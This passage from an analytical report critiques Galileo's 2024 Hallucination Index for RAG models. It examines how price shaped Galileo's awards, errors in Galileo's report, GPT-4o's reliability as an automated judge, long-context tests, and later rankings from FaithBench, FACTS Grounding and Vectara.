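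On 12 August, two weeks after the index appeared, Google cut Flash's price to $0.075 per million input tokens and $0.30 per million output tokens (Kilpatrick and Basu Mallick, 2024, *Gemini 1.5 Flash price drop with tuning rollout complete, and more*). At those prices, the 1,000 long queries would cost $7.56. The break-even cost of a failure would rise only to $3.69, because Sonnet's price accounts for nearly all of the difference in cost between the two models.

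These prices weaken Galileo's claim that open models avoid the "cost barriers" of closed ones. A later version of Galileo's web page gives Sonnet's prompt price as 3.41 times that of Llama 3.1 70B, which puts the open model at about $0.88 per million tokens. Flash, a closed model, cost less than half that in July. A firm may still prefer an open model because it can retrain the model on its own material or keep confidential documents on its own machines. Bhavsar makes both arguments, but the index didn't measure either benefit.

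### How price decided the awards

Galileo mostly used cost to choose between models with equal scores, as it had with Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus on the short test. It did the same on the medium test, where it chose Flash as the best closed model. On the long test, Galileo considered Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro comparable on price and performance, and picked Sonnet for its better results on the short and medium tests. Both models had scored 1.0 on the medium test, so only the short test can have made a difference.

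Llama-3-70B and Qwen2-72B tied on the short test, and Galileo preferred Llama because Qwen2's responses were 60% longer, which could raise the cost. The effect would be small in practice. The services that host open models charged the same for prompt and response tokens, so with a 2,000-token prompt, lengthening the answer from 200 to 320 tokens adds about 5% to the bill if both models have the same price per token.

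Galileo called Command R+ the "worst closed-source model" on the short test because it cost as much as Sonnet, although two others scored lower. That is a reasonable judgment about value, but Galileo was inconsistent. On the medium and long tests, it gave the same title to Claude 3 Haiku, which scored lowest but was also the cheapest closed model. Readers who see only the titles can't tell whether "worst" refers to accuracy or value.

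### Errors in the report and the later web page

The report contains errors that could mislead a buyer. Its summary of the medium test names Qwen1.5-72B as the best open model, but the detailed results name Qwen2-72B, and Qwen1.5-72B was not among the 22 models tested. The report also says that Qwen2-72B performed "on par" with Llama-3-70B on short and medium texts, although Llama-3-70B was not in the medium test because its context window was too small. CIO Dive repeated this claim. Finally, the report says that the next-longest context window among open models after Qwen2-72B's was 64,000 tokens, but its own list gives Qwen2-7B a window of 128,000.

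The same list credits Alibaba's Qwen1.5-32B to Snowflake and appears to swap the context windows of two Gemini models, giving Pro 1 million tokens and Flash 2 million. Elsewhere the report gives Flash 1 million, and Google's *Updated production-ready Gemini models, reduced 1.5 Pro pricing, increased rate limits* (2024) gives Pro 2 million. In its discussion of trends, Galileo includes Gemini among the open models, probably meaning Gemma, Google's open family. The press release carried by AIwire wrongly calls GPT-4o one of "last year's winners". OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, six months after the first index.

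Galileo later revised the results page on its website but kept the title and the count of 22 models. It corrected "Gemini" to "Gemma" and wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat o1, an OpenAI model that did not exist in July. The revised price comparisons use Llama 3.1 and an August version of GPT-4o. Galileo must have removed some of the original models or left the old count in place.

Galileo made the revision between 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released the first version of o1, and 21 November, the date of a stored copy with the same text. The page lists Sonnet's prompt price as 0.86 times that of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which matches Pro's July price of $3.50. Google cut that price by 64% from 1 October, so Galileo either made the revision in September or used out-of-date prices.

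The revised page also moved the overall value award from Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-4o-mini, for "near flawless performance for all tasks at affordable price". By then, Flash was cheaper. The software developer Simon Willison (2024), in *Gemini 1.5 Flash price drop*, listed GPT-4o-mini at $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens, exactly twice Flash's new prices. The award is still defensible because GPT-4o-mini would cost $7.56 more than Flash on the 1,000 long queries, and if it avoided half of Flash's 80 expected failures, the firm would pay about 19 cents for each one avoided.

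## Outside checks on the ranking, the judge and the long-context result

Galileo's ranking depends on an automated judge, so the best outside check is a comparison in which people mark the answers. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025) is one such comparison, and it includes Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Ten models each summarized the same 75 passages, and 11 annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, marked the unsupported parts. They called a hallucination "benign" if it was true or sensible but absent from the passage, "questionable" if readers might disagree about it, and "unwanted" if it contradicted the passage or had no support anywhere. Each summary received the worst label any annotator gave to any part of it.

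| Model | Unwanted hallucinations | Unwanted or questionable | Any hallucination | Galileo's short test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40% | 53% | 67% | 0.96 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 44% | 53% | 61% | 0.84 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48% | 61% | 83% | 0.97 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 56% | 64% | 69% | 0.94 |

Sonnet tied for third among the ten models when only unwanted hallucinations counted. It ranked fourth when questionable ones were included, and seventh when benign ones were included as well. GPT-4o ranked first or second on every count. An October 2024 preprint by Bao and colleagues (2024), which used 660 summaries instead of 750, had placed Sonnet fourth, fifth and seventh. Bao and colleagues say their ranking "slightly differs" from Galileo's, which put Sonnet first among closed models.

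The count of all hallucinations comes closest to Galileo's definition, which includes true but unsupported statements. By that count, the annotators found hallucinations in 62 of Sonnet's 75 summaries and 50 of GPT-4o's. If the summaries are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points, so the 16-point gap is probably not chance. The 8-point gap in unwanted hallucinations, or six summaries, could easily be chance. Sonnet did worse mainly because it added true information. The worst fault was a benign hallucination in 21% of its summaries, compared with 13% of GPT-4o's.

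An automated judge may let such additions pass. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) tested a judge built on OpenAI's o3-mini, which passed 50 of 84 summaries that people had labeled benign. If GPT-4o is similarly lenient, Galileo's index would have missed much of what put Sonnet seventh.

FaithBench is too narrow to overturn Galileo's ranking. Bao and colleagues chose passages for which automatic detectors disagreed about at least seven of the ten summaries, so the high percentages apply only to hard cases. Some passages were traps, such as texts that mixed up two people in the same profession. The middle half of the passages ran from 106 to 380 words, so the results are relevant only to Galileo's short test. The models also wrote summaries rather than answers to questions. Nine of the 16 authors worked at Vectara, a company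 that sells RAG software and runs a rival hallucination leaderboard.

The larger disagreement is over GPT-3.5-turbo, which Galileo scored 0.12 below GPT-4o. The FaithBench annotators found about as few hallucinations in its summaries as in GPT-4o's. Tamber and colleagues, using their own automated judge on 511 responses per model, also found similar rates, 14.9% for GPT-3.5 and 15.9% for GPT-4o. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the disagreement. Galileo's short test included questions that draw on several documents and calculations from financial reports, where a weaker model can easily reach a figure that the text doesn't support. Summaries require little of that reasoning. Galileo's scores are therefore a better guide for a firm whose questions involve calculation than for one that mainly wants summaries.

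### How accurate GPT-4o is as a judge

GPT-4o had a balanced accuracy of 56% as a judge on FaithBench. Balanced accuracy is the average of a judge's accuracy on hallucinated responses and its accuracy on sound ones, so guessing gives 50%. For nine of the 13 detectors in one breakdown, more than 70% of the errors were unwanted hallucinations that the detector had classified as sound.

Tamber and colleagues gave GPT-4o a slightly adapted version of the same prompt on four sets of summaries with human labels. It scored 85% on summaries from RAGTruth, 82% on summaries of meetings, 80% on an older collection and 63% on FaithBench. The average was 77%. The FaithBench score is higher than the original 56% partly because Tamber and colleagues used the majority label from the annotators and left out the benign and questionable cases. Galileo did not select its questions to confuse detectors, so the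 85% is probably closer to its judge's performance on the short test. For question answering, the task closest to Galileo's, Tamber and colleagues tested o3-mini instead of GPT-4o, and it scored 82% with an ordinary prompt.

Neither group tested ChainPoll's repeated polling. The nearest evidence comes from votes among different models. On RAGTruth summaries, a majority vote of three models reached 88.0% balanced accuracy, compared with 84.9% for o3-mini alone. On FaithBench, a panel of o3-mini and three weaker judges scored 80.2%, compared with 84.0% for o3-mini alone. Polling one model repeatedly should help less than polling a mixed panel, because every poll is subject to the same systematic errors.

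It is also unclear how much the written reasoning in ChainPoll helps. Bao and colleagues found that a step-by-step prompt from Google lowered GPT-4o's balanced accuracy from 56% to 52%, and they suspect that the reasoning leads models to wrong judgments. But Tamber and colleagues, using cleaner labels, found that GPT-4o did slightly better with a different Google prompt than with the prompt both groups had used.

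A judge's errors can shrink the measured gap between two models without changing their order. Suppose a judge catches 80% of hallucinated answers (its sensitivity) and passes 95% of sound ones (its specificity). If a model's true hallucination rate is *p*, the measured rate is 0.80*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*). A model that hallucinates in 3% of answers gets a measured rate of 2.4% + 4.85% = 7.25%, and one that hallucinates in 5% gets 4% + 4.75% = 8.75%. The gap shrinks from 2 points to 1.5, and about two thirds of the answers the judge rejects from the better model are sound.

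The order holds only if the judge is equally accurate on both models. If the better model's writing style makes the judge wrongly reject its sound answers two percentage points more often, specificity on that model drops to 93%, its measured rate becomes 9.19%, and it falls behind the other model.

The same arithmetic limits what Galileo's leading scores can show, if they are the share of answers the judge passed. Sonnet's 0.97 would mean GPT-4o, as judge, rejected 3% of Sonnet's answers, so the judge's specificity on them must have been at least about 97%. If the judge's balanced accuracy was 85%, as on the RAGTruth summaries, Sonnet's true hallucination rate could be anywhere from zero, if every rejection was a false alarm, to 4.3%, if none was. For GPT-4o's own answers, which scored 0.96, the range is zero to 5.7%. These ranges overlap almost entirely, so the judge could not reliably separate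 the two models even with an unlimited number of questions.

Human labels can make a judge much better. In FaithJudge, a method proposed by Tamber and colleagues, the judge first receives other summaries of the same article with annotators' marks on them. This raised GPT-4o's balanced accuracy on FaithBench from 63% to 80%. People must label several responses for every article beforehand, but the judge can then grade any number of new models on those articles. The FaithJudge ranking still reversed the annotators' order for six of the 45 pairs among the ten models. Vectara's older leaderboard, which uses a small detection model, reversed 16.

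### GPT-4o's marks for its own answers

GPT-4o was both Galileo's judge and one of the 22 models tested. A model may favor its own answers, for instance because it misreads a document the same way when checking an answer as when writing it. Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark, which asks for long answers based on a supplied document, guards against this by combining the verdicts of several judges. Tamber and colleagues contrast its three original judges (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) with Galileo's single judge.

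GPT-4o scored two Claude models 0.01 above itself on the short test. Tamber and colleagues found the same pattern when they had three other models judge one another with FaithJudge. The table gives the number of responses each judge marked as hallucinated.

| Judge | Gemini 2.0 Flash's responses | o3-mini's responses | Llama 4 Maverick's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 31 | 29 | 72 |
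| o3-mini | 52 | 64 | 105 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 71 | 94 | 110 |

No judge ranked itself first, but a judge can favor itself and still come second or third. Llama 4 Maverick found only 16 more hallucinated responses in its own work than in o3-mini's, while the other two judges found differences of 41 and 43. Llama may have undercounted its own hallucinations, or overcounted o3-mini's for some other reason. GPT-4o's place behind the two Claude models is therefore weak evidence that it judged impartially. A small bias could have narrowed Sonnet's lead, although the FaithBench annotators, who had no such bias, preferred GPT-4o's summaries.

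### Longer texts and harder questions

Four models had perfect scores in Galileo's needle test at up to 100,000 tokens, but a model can often pass such a test by matching words or phrases in the question to the text. NoLiMa (short for "No Literal Matching"), a benchmark that Modarressi and colleagues published in 2025, removes that shortcut. In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), the needle, or hidden sentence, is "Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House", and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. The two share no words that would lead a model to the answer, so the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden. The paper tests each needle at 26 positions in texts of more than 60,000 tokens. Galileo's turnover question required a much smaller step, from employees who left to a "turnover rate".

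NoLiMa is an imperfect fit for the index's purpose because the link to Dresden comes from the model's training, not the text. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) addresses this by adding a second needle that states the missing link, so the model has to combine two sentences from different parts of the text. In a contradictory version, the second needle conflicts with common knowledge, as it would if it put the opera house in another city. A model that relies on its training then gets the answer wrong, so this version directly tests closed-domain hallucination. Models must also cite the sentences they used. The texts run from 10,000 to 1 million characters, and the longest are roughly 250,000 tokens, two and a half times the length of Galileo's longest.

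The paper attributes the main difficulty to finding the evidence rather than reading it. Galileo's tests were unlikely to reveal this problem because even the longer ones required models to find only one plainly worded fact.

Vectara provides more direct evidence on length. It rebuilt its leaderboard in late 2025 with over 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, divided them into ten groups by length, and found that models generally hallucinated more often when summarizing the longer ones. Recent models showed this pattern at lengths where most models in Galileo's medium test had scored 1.0.

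Part of that increase may come from the length of the summaries. Vectara allows a summary to be up to a fifth as long as the article, and counts the whole summary as hallucinated if its detector's score falls below a threshold. If each sentence had a 1% chance of being unsupported, 5% of five-sentence summaries would contain an error, compared with 26% of 30-sentence ones, even if the model read both articles equally well. A firm that needs an error-free summary faces the higher risk whatever the cause. Galileo's finding that models did no worse on long documents may well hold for looking up a single fact, but firms shouldn't extend it to summaries of those documents.

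### Standings since 2024

Later rankings of answers based on supplied text disagree about which models are best. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 15 closed models on a second version of FACTS Grounding with improved judges. FACTS Grounding disqualifies responses that don't do what the user asked, and passes the rest only if the document fully supports them. A true but irrelevant sentence could pass Galileo's short test but would fail FACTS Grounding.

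Gemini 2.5 Pro led FACTS Grounding with 74.2%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro followed at 69% to 70%, too close to rank given margins of error of about 2 points. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 62.1% and OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2%. By March 2026 GPT-5.2 was leading with 76.17%, according to the newsletter The Aggregate Digest. That leader failed on nearly a quarter of the responses, while Galileo's winner had lost only 3% on short texts in 2024. Much of the difference must come from FACTS Grounding's longer answers and stricter rules, but firms can't conclude from Galileo's near-perfect scores that the problem was close to solved.

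Vectara's order was very different. Google's small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite ranked first, with hallucinations in 3.3% of its summaries, and versions of Mistral Large, DeepSeek-V3.2 and IBM's Granite 4 were close behind. Gemini 3 Pro hallucinated in 13.6% of its summaries and missed the top 25, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 all exceeded 10%. Vectara's test favors models that stay close to the source's wording, and Tamber and colleagues acknowledge that a model could avoid hallucinations entirely by copying the article. FACTS Grounding includes more varied tasks. Each company also has a stake in its own test. Google's models took three of the top four places on Google's benchmark, and Vectara grades its leaderboard with a detector that is one of its own products.

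Vectara's results support Galileo's view that open models could compete, since DeepSeek-V3.2 and Granite 4 are open. But OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B also had a hallucination rate above 10%. Tamber and colleagues compared models on 139 questions that came with documents. The open models Llama-3.3-70B and Phi-4 hallucinated in six answers each, GPT-4o in seven, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 13 and Gemini 2.0 Flash in only one. The small open model Llama-3.1-8B hallucinated in 17. The gap between open and closed models on this task was evidently smaller than the gaps within each group. All these results predate the models on sale at the end of 2026.

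### Later rankings and the sale to Cisco

Galileo had promised to update the index every two quarters, so a third edition was due around January 2025. The company seems not to have published one after revising the web page in autumn 2024, and it moved on to ranking agents, which are systems that use a language model to carry out tasks with software tools. *Launching Agent Leaderboard v2* (Bhavsar, 2025) presented a test built on long customer conversations in five industries. Galileo continued to list the Hallucination Index on its website beside the newer leaderboard.

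Cisco bought Galileo in 2026 and now sells the product as Splunk Agent Observability, named after Splunk, Cisco's monitoring-software business. Splunk markets it as a way to evaluate AI agents, track their costs and block unwanted actions as they happen.

Galileo sells evaluation tools, so it gains publicity from the ranking whichever model wins. News reports on the index also introduced readers to its product. APMdigest's *Galileo Releases New Hallucination Index*, for example, attributed the scores to Galileo's "proprietary evaluation metric, context adherence". Unlike Google, Galileo had no model of its own in the ranking, so it had no obvious reason to favor one developer, but it did want buyers to trust the judge. The index quoted favorable accuracy figures for ChainPoll. Galileo's much less flattering test against human labels, which used the older GPT-3.5 as judge, had appeared about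 eight weeks earlier in a research paper about a different product.
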